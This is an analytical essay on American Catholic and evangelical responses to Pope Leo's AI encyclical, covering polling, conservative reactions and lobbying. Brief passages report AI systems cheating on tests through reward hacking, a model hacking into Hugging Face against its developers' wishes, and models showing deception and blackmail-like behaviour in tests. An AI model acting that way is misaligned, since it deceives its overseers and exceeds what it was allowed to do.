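Leo spoke again about control and responsibility on October 30, 2026, in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita (30 ottobre 2026)*, a speech to AI scientists at a meeting organized by the Pontifical Academy for Life, which had launched the Rome Call. According to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*, he warned them against giving AI systems rights or legal personhood because this could obscure who was responsible for what the systems did. AFPBB News (2026) quoted him in its headline as saying that machines are not human, and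 reported that he wanted developers of AI agents to be clearly responsible for the agents' actions.

A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold legal rights and duties, own property and be sued. Companies are legal persons, so there is a precedent for extending this status to AI. Suppose an AI agent signs a contract with a customer and breaks it. If the agent were a legal person, the customer might have to sue the agent, which might own nothing, while its developer kept the profits. Under Leo's position, the customer could hold a human being or a company accountable.

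He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight. That would cover airstrikes and presumably prison sentences. But a person who approves hundreds of recommendations an hour provides little oversight, so the rule would work only if people had enough time and information to reject a recommendation.

Leo told the scientists that many of the ethical principles for AI were already known, and that the world now needed institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice. His proposal is close to the treaty Francis had asked for and goes well beyond the Rome Call, in which companies made promises but faced no penalty for breaking them. The proposal would meet more resistance in Washington than Leo's views on dignity, because many American conservatives dislike international bodies.

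### Agreement and disagreement with AI safety researchers

AI safety researchers, who study how to prevent AI from causing serious harm, share many of the Vatican's concerns. Like the Vatican, they worry that nobody fully understands how large neural networks reach their results and that competition encourages recklessness, and they believe companies should not be the only judges of their own products. Many want independent oversight and international agreements. A Catholic could support the same policies for religious rather than technical reasons.

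They differ over where the danger comes from. *Antiqua et Nova* says that AI systems ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them. Many safety researchers doubt this, because a system trained by rewarding some of its behavior may learn a goal that earns the reward but isn't what its developers wanted. A system rewarded for high test scores, for example, may learn to cheat. The OpenAI model that hacked into Hugging Face was not following its developers' wishes.

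The difference affects what each side would ask of a company. If harm comes from bad human goals, it matters most that conscientious people are in charge and that laws restrain the rest. If a system can acquire goals that nobody chose, conscientious people also need reliable ways to find out what it has learned and to stop it. A responsible developer would want such methods, so the pope's emphasis on responsibility is compatible with this concern, but it doesn't provide the methods.

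The Vatican would also object to a future that some safety researchers would count as a success. The researchers would have solved their main problem if a superintelligence did exactly what people wanted, cured diseases and made everybody rich. But Leo could still object if people had stopped working, thinking for themselves and caring for one another because the machine did it better. The dicasteries even warn that people might fall into idolatry, turning to AI for the meaning they should seek in God and ending up worshipping something they made.

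### Objections and replies

In the 1950 paper that introduced his test, Turing discussed the religious argument that machines cannot think because thinking requires a soul, which God gives to humans but not to machines. He replied that this seemed to limit God's power, since an all-powerful God could give a soul to anything suitable, including a machine. The dicasteries have an answer, because they think of a human being as one nature, both bodily and spiritual. In their view, the soul is not a separate thing that God could place in any container, and a computer does not have a living body.

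Some secular philosophers agree that imitation isn't thought. John Searle argued in 1980 that a computer could follow rules for arranging Chinese characters well enough to seem fluent without understanding a word. Others reply that behaving intelligently in every situation is all there is to being intelligent. The Vatican's conclusion that machines can't think therefore depends on a view of the mind that many philosophers and computer scientists reject.

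This debate may not matter much for safety. A chess program wins whether or not it understands chess, and an AI system that only imitated planning could still carry out a dangerous plan. The dicasteries can reply that their argument is about human worth and responsibility, and that they say elsewhere that people could lose control of AI. But they also call AI "a pale reflection of humanity", which could easily lead a reader to conclude that it will never be powerful enough to threaten anyone.

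Another objection is that refusing an AI system any rights could be cruel if it were conscious and able to suffer, which some philosophers think might one day happen. Leo's argument about responsibility does not settle this, because a law could protect a system from mistreatment and still make its developer pay for the damage it caused. The Vatican's deeper reason is that human dignity comes from God and does not depend on abilities, so no ability could give a machine the same dignity. But Catholics already accept that people should not make animals suffer needlessly, though animals do not have human dignity either. They could take the same view of a machine if they became convinced that it could suffer.

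Many Americans, like the father in the earlier example, worry that China will not slow down. If the United States followed the pope's advice and China did not, the less scrupulous government might end up with the better weapons. Leo responds by calling for international institutions that would bind both countries. This answers the objection only if governments can check that others are keeping their promises. Inspectors can count missiles, but software is easy to copy and hide, so they would probably have to monitor things that are harder to conceal, such as large data centers.

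The objection most likely to matter in American politics is that a pope has no expertise in AI. Leo conceded in May that the Church had no technical answers and did not want to displace the experts, but said it could offer wisdom about what human beings are. That division of labor is reasonable when moral and technical questions are separate, but they often overlap. Whether to delay the release of a new system, for example, depends on both how much risk people should accept and how dangerous the system is. A Catholic politician who opposes regulation could therefore accept everything Leo says about dignity and still call AI policy outside a pope's competence, as Jeb Bush and Rick Santorum did with the climate.

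## How American Catholics and Republicans received Pope Leo's warning

Pope Leo published *Magnifica Humanitas* while he and President Trump were quarreling in public about war. According to Pew Research Center, Leo had spoken out against the war in Iran in April 2026 and blamed war on unnamed leaders with a "delusion of omnipotence". Trump replied on social media that the pope was "WEAK on Crime, and terrible for Foreign Policy". He also claimed that Leo was elected because Trump was in the White House, according to Religion News Service's *Pope Leo is very popular, though partisan polarization is growing, survey finds* (2026). Trump then posted a picture of himself in robes, laying a glowing hand on a sick man, and later deleted it. Leo told reporters he was not afraid of the Trump administration.

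Many American Catholics had already heard their president attack Pope Leo before the encyclical came out on May 25, so it is hard to tell from polls about Leo how people received his warning about AI.

### Leo's ratings before and after the quarrel

Pew surveyed 9,750 adults, including 1,848 Catholics, from May 26 to June 1, starting the day after the letter appeared. The baseline is Pew's survey from July and early August 2025, when Leo had been pope for only two or three months and 3% of Americans said they knew a lot about him (Pew Research Center, 2025). Net favorability is the share with a favorable view minus the share with an unfavorable one.

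| Catholics' view of Leo | August 2025 | June 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans, favorable | 84% | 72% | −12 |
| Republicans, unfavorable | 6% | 22% | +16 |
| Republicans, net | +78 | +50 | −28 |
| Democrats, favorable | 89% | 84% | −5 |
| Democrats, unfavorable | 2% | 5% | +3 |
| Democrats, net | +87 | +79 | −8 |

The partisan gap in net favorability grew from 9 points to 29. Sampling error can't explain the Republican change. Roughly 830 of the Catholics in the 2026 survey were Republicans or leaned Republican, and if the 2025 sample was about as large, a change in their favorable share has a margin of error of 5 or 6 points. The Democrats' 5-point fall is barely larger than its margin of error.

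Some Catholics may have left the Republican Party without changing their minds about the pope, but departures on the scale the surveys suggest would explain very little of the 12-point fall in his favorable rating among Catholic Republicans. In Pew's large survey of 2023 and 2024, 49% of Catholics were on the Republican side, compared with 45% in this one. If 4 of every 100 Catholics left and all 4 liked Leo, the favorable share among those who stayed would drop only from 84% to about 83%.

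Between Pew's two surveys, Leo criticized the treatment of immigrants, clashed with Trump and published the encyclical, so the surveys can't show what caused the fall. Other polls help date it. In November 2025, a month after Leo's remarks about immigrants, a poll of 1,000 Catholic voters found that 70% viewed him favorably, 4% unfavorably and 26% neutrally, Catholic News Agency reported. His criticism of immigration policy had evidently not yet turned many of them against him, although some of his critics may have chosen the neutral answer.

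YouGov (2026) polled Americans from April 17 to 20, just after the clash over Iran and five weeks before the encyclical. Leo's net rating was −13 among Republicans, +76 among Democrats and +32 overall, with 55% of Americans viewing him favorably. Both overall figures were the same when YouGov polled again from May 29 to June 1, after the encyclical (Economist/YouGov, 2026). His rating had therefore been just as high before the encyclical, although OSV News, a Catholic news agency, reported the later poll under a headline about the pope's high rating "after AI encyclical" (Scanlon, *Poll*).

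The Republican decline therefore seems to have come mostly from the dispute over the war. Some Republicans may have disagreed with Leo about Iran, while others may have followed Trump's lead. When YouGov showed people three of Leo's remarks about peace, more Republicans agreed than disagreed with each one. But when asked whose side they took on the war, 66% chose Trump and Vice President JD Vance and 10% chose Leo. Loyalty to Trump would explain this, though a supporter of the war could also sincerely agree with a general call for diplomacy.

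### Which Republicans still like him

Republicans are divided over Leo. In YouGov's April poll, his net rating was −27 among Republicans who support Trump's MAGA movement and +14 among those who don't. Catholic Republicans gave him +15. If a fifth of Republicans are Catholic, as Pew's surveys imply, the rest must have rated him at about −20. The gap between Catholic and other Republicans is therefore about 35 points, although the two groups may also differ in ways other than faith.

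YouGov's net rating of +15 is far below the +50 Pew found six weeks later. YouGov ran its poll within days of the clash. The poll probably included little more than 100 Catholic Republicans, so its figure could easily be off by 15 points or more. Pew also counts Republican-leaning independents, who may be less attached to Trump.

PRRI's *One Year In, Pope Leo XIV Reveals Political Divides Among U.S. Catholics* reports lower favorability than Pew but the same gap between the parties, with 79% of Catholic Democrats and 67% of Catholic Republicans viewing Leo favorably. In 2015, about two years into Francis's papacy, PRRI found that 95% of Catholic Democrats and 90% of Catholic Republicans viewed him favorably. Shortly before Francis died in 2025, Pew found 88% and 69%. The party gap in views of Francis grew by 14 points in a decade, while Leo's has grown by 7 in less than a year. Catholic Republicans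 still view Leo slightly more favorably than they viewed Francis shortly before his death.

If Catholics respond to Leo's warning as they did to Francis's in Buckley's experiment, those who dislike him are the most likely to reject it. A quarrel about Iran could therefore make him less persuasive on AI, even to people who have never disagreed with him about it.

But most Catholic Republicans haven't taken Trump's side against Leo. In Pew's survey, 28% of them said only that Leo had been too critical of Trump, 21% said only the reverse, and 11% said both. The remaining 40% blamed neither or gave no answer. Trump's attacks may also have hurt his standing. In YouGov's April poll, 49% of Republicans disliked or hated the picture of Trump in robes, while 27% liked it. Among conservatives who attend services weekly, 67% disliked or hated it.

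Trump's approval among Catholics has fallen further since then. It dropped from 47% at the start of his second term to 30% in October 2026, as Scanlon (2026) reported in *Pew*. These figures cover Catholics of all parties, so many of those who stopped approving of him may never have been Republicans. In April, Catholic Republicans still gave him a net rating of +71.

Catholics who like the pope don't necessarily follow him. In November 2025 more than 95% of the US bishops voted to oppose indiscriminate mass deportation, and Leo had criticized deportations several times. But 54% of Catholic voters supported deportations on a broad scale in a poll that month, according to *Magnifica Humanitas is not so bad for digital minds*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. This appears to be the same poll in which 70% viewed Leo favorably, so many of these voters evidently liked him but disagreed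 with him about immigration. Trump also remained popular with Catholics despite the Church's criticism, according to RealClearReligion's *Catholic Voters Still Back Trump, EWTN News/RealClear Poll Finds* (2025).

### Agreement with words that nobody attributed to him

No published poll appears to have asked Americans whether they had heard of *Magnifica Humanitas* and what they then thought of AI. Its US audience is certainly limited, since 9% of Catholics in Pew's survey and 15% of all Americans in PRRI's had never heard of Leo. After *Laudato Si'*, pollsters found within a month that 40% of Catholics had heard of the letter.

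The nearest substitute is YouGov's poll of May 29 to June 1, which included two statements adapted from the encyclical. Eighty-three percent of Americans agreed that AI has no feelings and cannot understand things like love and work from its own experience, and 7% disagreed. Sixty-one percent agreed that people can embrace AI to relieve suffering and open up new possibilities if they keep their capacity for relationship and love, and 22% disagreed.

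YouGov asked people whether they agreed with statements Pope Leo had made about AI, without telling them the statements were his. People who liked the pope and people who disliked him agreed at similar rates, according to YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more* (2026). The pollsters suggest that his ideas about AI are less polarizing than other aspects of his papacy.

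That is good news for Leo, but the two statements are among the mildest in the encyclical. Leo doesn't call for a law or describe AI as dangerous in either one, and a technology executive could have made the second. In the same poll, only 22% agreed with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that if anybody builds a superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. Agreement with the two statements doesn't show how people would respond to Leo's call for independent oversight or for disarming AI.

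YouGov's question about AI did not name anyone, which removed the influence of the messenger, as in Toscano and Stone's survey. People's opinion of the pope made little difference to their answers. When YouGov asked people to choose between named leaders on Iran, Republicans overwhelmingly rejected the pope. Leo may be less divisive on AI than on war, or Republicans may not have known whose words they were judging.

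A pollster could test whether Pope Leo's name changes people's agreement with the warning by including it for a random half of the sample, but an ordinary poll is too small to detect a modest effect. YouGov's 1,604 respondents probably included about 530 Republicans, or 265 in each half. With groups that small, his name would have to change Republicans' agreement by about 12 points for the poll to detect it reliably. Even the party cues in Tappin and Hewitt's experiment moved opinion by only about 8 points.

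### Praise and objections from conservatives

After *Laudato Si'*, Jeb Bush and Rick Santorum, both Catholics, told Republicans that the climate was outside the pope's competence. Vance, the most senior Catholic Republican in 2026 and a former Silicon Valley worker, responded more warmly to Leo's encyclical. He said he had read only parts of it, but that it sounded "very profound" and was what one would hope for from a leader of the Church. Beecher Local's *Pope's AI warnings match Americans' responses; Cabinet reaction mixed* reported his remarks two days after the encyclical came out.

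Vance had clashed with Leo over Iran only weeks before he praised the letter. His praise gave other Catholic Republicans an example of how to disagree with the pope about war and still listen to him about AI. But it did not commit the administration to anything, because he could welcome the letter as the kind of thing popes write and still ignore what it asks of governments.

Interior Secretary Doug Burgum was less polite, and he more or less dismissed Leo's warnings as "editorializing". Like Bush and Santorum, he treated the encyclical as one man's opinion on a subject outside a pope's job. Because the vice president and a cabinet secretary responded so differently, Republicans got no clear cue from their party about the encyclical in its first days.

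Daniel McCarthy, who edits the conservative journal *Modern Age*, agreed with Leo about AI but not about politics. In *Pope Leo Needs Trump to Tame AI*, he agrees that a few executives have too much power over AI, that the public should know whose ethics they are building into it, and that machines do no moral thinking of their own. He objects to the institutions Leo relies on. The encyclical calls the United Nations and other international bodies essential, but it also praises democracy for letting citizens replace their leaders and for keeping power from small elites. McCarthy asks how democratic most international organizations are by that standard.

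McCarthy's second argument is that AI is developing too fast for companies, unions, scientists and governments to negotiate over it, so the country needs a strong president with a mandate from the voters. McCarthy argues that Leo should have written in language Trump and his voters could accept, because rules on AI would need their support. He thinks Leo went beyond the necessary disagreements and took on a liberal, internationalist agenda that even includes global warming, though he does not want the pope to trim Catholic teaching to suit Trump.

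McCarthy may be right that the passages on the United Nations and the climate lost Leo support. The father who distrusts federal agencies would probably like rules from the United Nations even less, and that could undo much of the letter's moral appeal to him, as the second pastor's objection did in the earlier example. But nobody has tested whether conservatives respond better to the encyclical without those passages. Leo was also writing to readers worldwide, many of whom trust their own president less than McCarthy trusts his.

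McCarthy's plan depends on a president who wants to regulate AI, and a strong executive can change course as quickly as he can act. In June, National Catholic Register reported that Trump had signed an order asking AI companies to give the government access to certain models that might be a security risk, which was some sign that he wanted regulation. Anthony Granado, who represents the US bishops in Washington, saw the order as a turning point and spoke of an internal debate at the White House. Three months later, Trump called fears about AI a hoax and let the companies police themselves.

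Some evangelicals defended the letter against their own side's objections. Donald Sweeting, a former president of Colorado Christian University, made the fullest case in Christian Daily's *Read this before being tempted to dismiss the Pope's AI warning* (2026). He told readers that he does not recognize the pope's authority, and said it would annoy conservatives that Leo rejects free-market absolutism, asks for "adequate regulatory tools" and says that just-war theory, the traditional Christian account of when a war is justified, is outdated.

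A Wall Street Journal editorial had suggested that Leo was conforming to left-wing ideology. Sweeting replied that wanting oversight may simply be prudent, because AI developers admit they don't fully understand their systems and have reported deception and behavior resembling blackmail in controlled tests. He doubted that competing companies would restrain themselves, expected little from the Trump administration and thought international rules would be hard to verify. His main complaints were that Leo hadn't written more about AI's threat to faith and reason, and hadn't told people looking for salvation in technology to look to Christ instead.

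Russell Moore was more enthusiastic. Two days after the encyclical was published, his newsletter *All Christians Should Listen to Pope Leo on AI* (2026) called it a protest that "this Protestant can gladly join". A column published the same day in the right-wing Daily Caller, *Pope Leo's AI Warning Isn't Just For Catholics* (2026), was also sympathetic. These writers can reach Protestants who would never read an encyclical, and in April non-Catholic Republicans were the group that liked Leo least. However, each writer chose to support the encyclical, and no Protestant body has to repeat what a pope teaches.

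Some members of the tech right have been openly hostile to Leo. According to TORCH, a humanities research center at Oxford, an investor whose firm has backed OpenAI and Mistral AI mocked one of the pope's statements with a meme, then deleted it after a backlash. In a lecture at Cambridge, the investor Peter Thiel speculated about who the antichrist might be and warned of a pope who allied himself with a "woke" American president.

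The letter also has admirers whom many conservatives may not trust. America Magazine's *Why Pope Leo's A.I. encyclical is resonating with tech leaders* (2026) called it "now viral", and the magazine's *Anna Rowlands on the 'Magnifica Humanitas' debates* (2026) reported that it had galvanized online creators who oppose AI. Some people discussed whether workers could cite it to claim a religious exemption from using AI. Bill Gates and a congressman from Silicon Valley had endorsed it by September, according to *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical* (McLellan, 2026).

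The letter's popularity online spreads its message, but it could also lead conservatives to infer that the letter is aligned with the left. Catholic Republicans who come to think of Leo as a "woke pope" could dismiss him on AI without considering his arguments. Nobody has measured how many think of him that way, or whether the letter's online fans are mostly on the left.

### The bishops take it to Congress

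American bishops were lobbying on AI well before the encyclical. In June 2025, several committee chairmen of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) asked Congress for a regulatory framework based on ethical principles. They quoted Leo, who had been pope for a month, in their *Joint Letter on Artificial Intelligence Principles and Priorities* (2025). Around the same time, a New York state senator cited Leo's concern in *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, an article opposing a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation.

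In March 2026 the USCCB wrote to the House of Representatives that it preferred the Senate's bill to protect children online, S.1748, to the House's version, H.R. 7757 (USCCB, 2026). The Senate bill would set a minimum standard that states could exceed, while the House bill would preempt the states' own laws. The bishops also quoted Leo on the need for tools to guide young people's use of technology. Their position on preemption matches that of populist Republicans who want states to be free to regulate AI companies.

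S.1748 is the Kids Online Safety Act, introduced by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. It would require social media platforms, video games and streaming services to add protections for minors and give parents more control. It would also cover some of the AI those platforms use, including chatbots and recommendation algorithms. Granado told the Register in June that it was a "good start" on the guardrails Leo had asked for. The bill had 76 cosponsors from both parties but had been stuck in the Senate since 2025.

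Granado, who represents the bishops, said that everyone he talked to in Washington was excited about Leo, but politicians have good reason to be pleasant to him. The bishops were already asking for regulation in 2025, so the encyclical can't have caused their position. It may have made legislators more willing to listen, but by late June no federal bill had passed as a result.

Legislative staff in Minnesota asked the Minnesota Catholic Conference, which represents the state's bishops, to have its chaplain lead a study group on the encyclical. The conference had supported a new state law requiring parental consent before a child under 16 can open a social media account. The bishops had also backed a ban on minors' recreational use of AI chatbots, which failed in the same session. Jason Adkins, the conference's director, says the ban remains a priority because chatbots can make vulnerable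 children dependent on artificial companionship and have encouraged some to harm themselves.

Nearly all of these bills are about children, which is sensible politics because conservative parents can support them without trusting the United Nations or believing in superintelligence. But a law on parental consent would not stop a company from building a system it could not control. The bishops' concerns go beyond children, and the USCCB's overview of its AI positions, which now quotes the encyclical, covers workers' rights.

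Lobbying also reaches legislators rather than parishioners. According to The Tablet's *Long Before Pope Leo's Encyclical, Bishops Tackled AI Implementation* (2026), Archbishop Paul Coakley, the USCCB's president, welcomed *Magnifica Humanitas* as a reminder that no technology can replace a child of God, and the USCCB's Committee on Doctrine is to coordinate the response. Within a month of *Laudato Si'*, only about 9% of American Catholics had heard about that encyclical at Mass. Priests who preach on *Magnifica Humanitas* should at least find a friendly audience, since 85% of Catholics who attend Mass every week view Leo favorably and 11% unfavorably.

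## What evangelical leaders have said about AI

American evangelicals have no bishops to pass on a common teaching about AI, so their leaders usually publish signed statements to show that a position has support. A churchgoer who has never heard of a statement may recognize a pastor or ministry leader among its signers and conclude that people like himself agree with it. But signers speak only for themselves, and opponents can publish their own signed statement, as they did in the dispute over climate change.

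Churches in the Southern Baptist Convention send delegates to an annual meeting in June, where they vote on resolutions that a committee has prepared. The resolutions are not binding, but Richard Land, who led the Convention's public-policy arm from 1988 to 2013, wrote in The Christian Post's *So. Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI* (2023) that a resolution is "a serious indicator" of what Southern Baptists agree on at a particular time. Alford (2023) noted in *SBC becomes first major denomination to pass resolution on artificial intelligence* that resolutions also guide the denomination's lobbyists.

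Pastors and broadcasters can speak about AI without collecting signatures or holding a vote. A pastor who is worried about AI can preach about it next Sunday, and a radio ministry can broadcast the same message to listeners in every state.

### Southern Baptist principles

In April 2019 the Convention's public-policy arm, the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. About 65 leaders signed it at first, including the Convention's president, J. D. Greear, according to Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019). Wayne Grudem, a theologian who had argued against limits on carbon dioxide, also signed. Jim Daly, the president of Focus on the Family, signed too, according to The Christian Post's *Evangelicals unveil statement on artificial intelligence, say the church needs to engage*. Daly's predecessor, James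 Dobson, had led the opposition to evangelical climate advocates. The statement therefore drew signers from the side that had resisted climate action, although it did not ask them to support any law.

The text, which appears in *The Work of Our Hands*, a 2025 ERLC guide for churches, has 12 articles that each affirm some claims and deny others. According to the first, God created every human being in his image, with equal worth and the ability to make moral choices, and entrusted the care of creation to humanity alone. On this view, people should never use technology to take over that role or treat a machine as having human worth.

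Most of the other articles apply this idea. Under these articles, people cannot hand their moral responsibility to any AI "that will ever be created", because only human beings will answer to God for what they do. In war, people must oversee or review any lethal action that AI substantially enables. Governments must never hand their authority to govern to AI, however advanced it becomes. The Vatican's later teaching on AI rests on the same view of human worth.

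The signers warned about biased systems, coercive uses of personal data, AI for sexual pleasure, and AI that puts people under the power of the state. They asked churches to help people who lose their jobs. They also said the public should help shape AI policy rather than leave it to developers or governments.

They expected AI to "far surpass many human abilities" but wrote that they did not fear the future, because nothing people create could thwart God's plan. In the ERLC's *Nine months later*, Jason Thacker, who led the project, listed advanced AGI among the issues that were not yet pressing. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Thacker also wrote that the drafters had not claimed to speak for all evangelicals.

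This confidence in God's plan is compatible with believing that AI could cause a catastrophe. Christians have long believed that God rules over plagues and wars without thinking them harmless. The signers acknowledged that AI posed risks if people used it unwisely. They were certain only that no machine would replace human beings as the bearers of God's image, which is a claim about human worth that would still be true if a machine took control of a government.

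Early reviewers thought the statement was better on theology than on technology. David Brenner of the group AI and Faith found it weaker on the practical problems of the newest systems. Tripp Parker, who led machine-learning work at Amazon, called it somewhat "anemic" on how sin affects the people who develop AI. Russell Moore, the ERLC's president at the time, spoke in more worried terms than those in his organization's statement. He said no issues kept him awake at night like those surrounding technology and AI.

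The Southern Baptist Convention adopted its own resolution in June 2023 and became the first national denomination with a definitive statement on the ethics of AI, according to The Baptist Paper's *SBC messengers adopt historic resolution on the ethics of AI*. Land wrote that the delegates approved it overwhelmingly. *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies* again starts from the belief that humans are made in the image of God. It objects that developers often build technologies merely to increase profit and efficiency, which gravely harms human dignity. The delegates wanted to approach AI with "eschatological hope" (confidence in how God will bring history to its end) rather than with fear or uncritical enthusiasm.

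The delegates also called on leaders in government and industry to "develop, maintain, regulate, and use" AI with the utmost care. A lobbyist can quote the word "regulate", but the delegates did not name a rule they wanted, so supporters of the resolution, like supporters of Leo's encyclical, can still disagree about nearly every bill.

The 2025 guide applies these principles to 12 situations that a pastor might face. In one, a pastor preaches AI-drafted sermons. The ERLC researchers say that preparing a sermon is meant to change the preacher, so he should use AI only after studying the passage himself. In another, a lonely teenager has grown attached to a chatbot, and his parents find that he has been discussing sexuality and self-harm with it. The researchers recommend honest conversation, shared access to his devices, parental controls and professional help if he needs it. They also say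 that policymakers must recognize what such conversations are doing to people, but most of their advice is for families and churches.

### The letter to President Trump

The Reverends Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote an open letter about AI to President Trump in May 2025. Both already had ties to Trump. Rodriguez had spoken at his first inauguration, and Moore had served on an evangelical board for his first campaign, Perrigo reported for TIME in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*.

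*Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), a web page from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, gives the full letter and names 32 signers. They include Doug Clay, who heads the Assemblies of God, a Pentecostal denomination, and Tim Clinton, president of the American Association of Christian Counselors. At least nine of the 32 hold positions in the Assemblies of God or in Rodriguez's own organization, the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference. None signed as an officer of the Southern Baptist Convention. The letter therefore carries the most weight with Pentecostal and Hispanic evangelicals, and Hispanic evangelicals are less firmly Republican than white ones.

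The letter's religious argument is about providence, God's guidance of events, and the letter never mentions the image of God. Moore and Rodriguez tell Trump that God has made him the world's leader at this moment partly so that he can guide AI. They say he has been positioned for "such a time as this", a phrase from the Book of Esther. Esther, a Jewish queen of Persia, learns of a plot to kill her people. Her cousin tells her that she may have become queen for such a time as this, and warns her that she will perish if she keeps silent. Evangelicals who know the story could take the phrase to imply that Trump has a duty to act, as well as complimenting him.

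The signers say the country should quickly develop AI tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems, but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody ...". By contrast, evangelical leaders said in 2019, six years earlier, that they weren't afraid, even though they expected AI to surpass people in many ways.

Their request is much milder than their warning. They suggest that Trump have a new or existing advisory council consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. Its members would include people of faith, ethicists and others whose main motive is not commercial. Moore said in The Christian Post's *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council* that the council should be nonpartisan and should not be mainly concerned with economic or military dominance.

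Moore described himself in the same interview as "both an AI accelerationist and also an AI alarmist". He wanted the United States and its allies to innovate faster than anyone else, and he complained that "bad, paranoid policy" had stopped nuclear power in America for 30 years. Moore saw nuclear power as a useful technology that people feared too much, while Pope Leo's comparison of AI with nuclear technology draws on the Church's campaign for disarmament.

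The signers fully accept the race with China. "There is no alternative," they write. "We must win." They add that there are limits to what America should sacrifice to win. This position is coherent if the race is to build useful tools. But Perrigo points out that the president had embraced the idea of a race to AGI. In that race, the winner might be the first country to build the machine the letter warns about. The signers don't say what America should do if China is close to building such a machine.

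The letter's friendly tone makes it hard for Trump's supporters to dismiss the signers as his enemies, as many Republicans could dismiss Leo after the quarrel over Iran. Perrigo calls the language "adulatory", but notes that the letter's view of how to govern AI differs from the president's. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks had warned that regulation would endanger America's lead, and other White House advisers dismissed the idea that AI might escape human control. Praising Trump let Moore and Rodriguez disagree with that policy without seeming to oppose him. A council without powers would also not alarm people who distrust federal agencies.

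Under the averaging model, this approach might reduce the support that the warning gains. The father in the earlier example began at 35 out of 100 in his support for a safety-testing law. If he reads the warning about uncontrollable machines and gives it a value of 90 and a weight of 1, his support rises to about 43. But the letter also tells him that America must win the race. If that doubles the weight he gives to the thought that China will not slow down, his support rises only to 40. If he also gives the warning a weight of 2 because it comes from friends of the president, his support rises to about 46. By this reckoning, the praise and the talk of winning help the cause only if they make readers take the warning much more seriously.

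The signers made other concessions by asking nothing of the companies, setting no deadline and proposing no concrete rules. They also tied their warning to Trump's judgment. When he called fears about AI a hoax in September 2026, readers who believed God had chosen him to guide AI had a religious reason to side with him over the signers.

The May 2025 coverage of the letter includes no reply from Trump, and it isn't clear whether he created the council. If he did, it had no visible effect on his policy, since sixteen months after the letter he let the AI companies police themselves.

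### From Rome to Congress

Johnnie Moore signed a stronger statement five months after the letter. The American Security Foundation organized a summit of Jewish and Christian leaders in Rome in late October 2025. The evangelical signers included Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals (NAE), and Gabriel Salguero of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition, according to Christian Daily International's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*. Kristine Torjesen signed for BioLogos, a group that works on faith and science. Ryan T. Anderson, president of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank in Washington, also signed, according to the center's *EPPC President Ryan T. Anderson and Fellow Carter Snead Sign Groundbreaking AI*.

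Jews and Christians share the Book of Genesis, so the signers could begin with the belief that God formed all people in his image and likeness. They inferred that people have dignity and rights and are responsible to God for the world. They then named harms AI was already causing. Some systems gave unreliable answers, some discriminated against vulnerable groups, and others encouraged people to give up their own judgment. The signers asked for independent evaluation of AI systems and safeguards for children.

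The Rome signers also drew what they called a "moral red line" against developing superintelligence until people agree that it is safe and controllable and the broader public wants it. The letter to Trump had opposed machines that nobody could control, but it left the judgment to the president and his advisers. The Rome signers' rule would give the public a say and make a company wait even if it was confident in its own methods.

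It's hard to obey the red line and still be certain of winning the race with China. Moore could reply that the signers wanted a collective agreement, which would bind China as well. But the statement doesn't say how to reach such an agreement, or who would decide whether a system was safe enough. It also draws on Pope Francis's Rome Call and the United Nations' declaration of human rights, which some conservatives may hold against it.

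Kim's signature is a change from 2006, when the NAE declined to take a position on global warming, though a president's signature is not a vote by the association's members. In 2026 he made his case in the Wall Street Journal. In *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, Kim explained that rulers in the ancient Near East had used the idea of God's image to justify their own power, but that Genesis gave the same status to everyone, "man and woman, slave and sovereign".

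From this Kim argued that the purpose of technology is to raise human worth, and that the market alone won't protect children, truth or dignity. He praised Leo's encyclical and called regulation "a guardrail, not a brake", a careful phrase for a business newspaper whose editorial page had criticized the encyclical. Kim also said the Rome group had met again in Athens in late May, with other faith leaders, to develop and apply its ethical principles.

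The NAE has supported at least one demand on Congress that, unlike most of the other requests, is specific enough for a legislator to know how to vote. Forty-three faith leaders, including one or more from the NAE, asked lawmakers not to use the annual defense bill to preempt state AI laws. MacKenzie reported in *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption* that they were worried about the dignity of work, human intellect and the boundaries of consent.

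In another appeal to Congress, in April 2026, faith leaders asked the heads of the House and Senate Armed Services Committees for clear and enforceable rules to keep lethal force under human control, according to Rocco's *Faith Leaders Urge Congress to Establish Guardrails on AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons*. Axios broke the news on April 17 in *Faith leaders urge Congress to limit AI weapons* (2026). The letter goes further than the 2019 principles, which required human "oversight or review" of lethal action, a requirement an army could meet by reviewing a strike after it had killed people.

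The signers listed by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) include several rabbis, the co-director of Mormon Women for Ethical Government, the co-founder of a Buddhist initiative on AI and an engineering professor at Notre Dame. Ray Kim of the International Center for Religion & Diplomacy signed both this letter and the one to Trump. Because the appeal was interfaith, a white evangelical in Alabama might find few signers from his own community. Its breadth may matter more to a committee chairman, because it shows that support isn't limited to one religion.

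### The Brentwood Statement

Few evangelical documents on AI have had as much institutional support as the *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026), which Lifeway Christian Resources, the Southern Baptist publisher, released in June. Pastors, professors and representatives of every national Southern Baptist body met in Brentwood, Tennessee, in April to help write it, and Thacker was again the principal drafter. The statement thanks the presidents of the ERLC and all six Southern Baptist seminaries for their cooperation.

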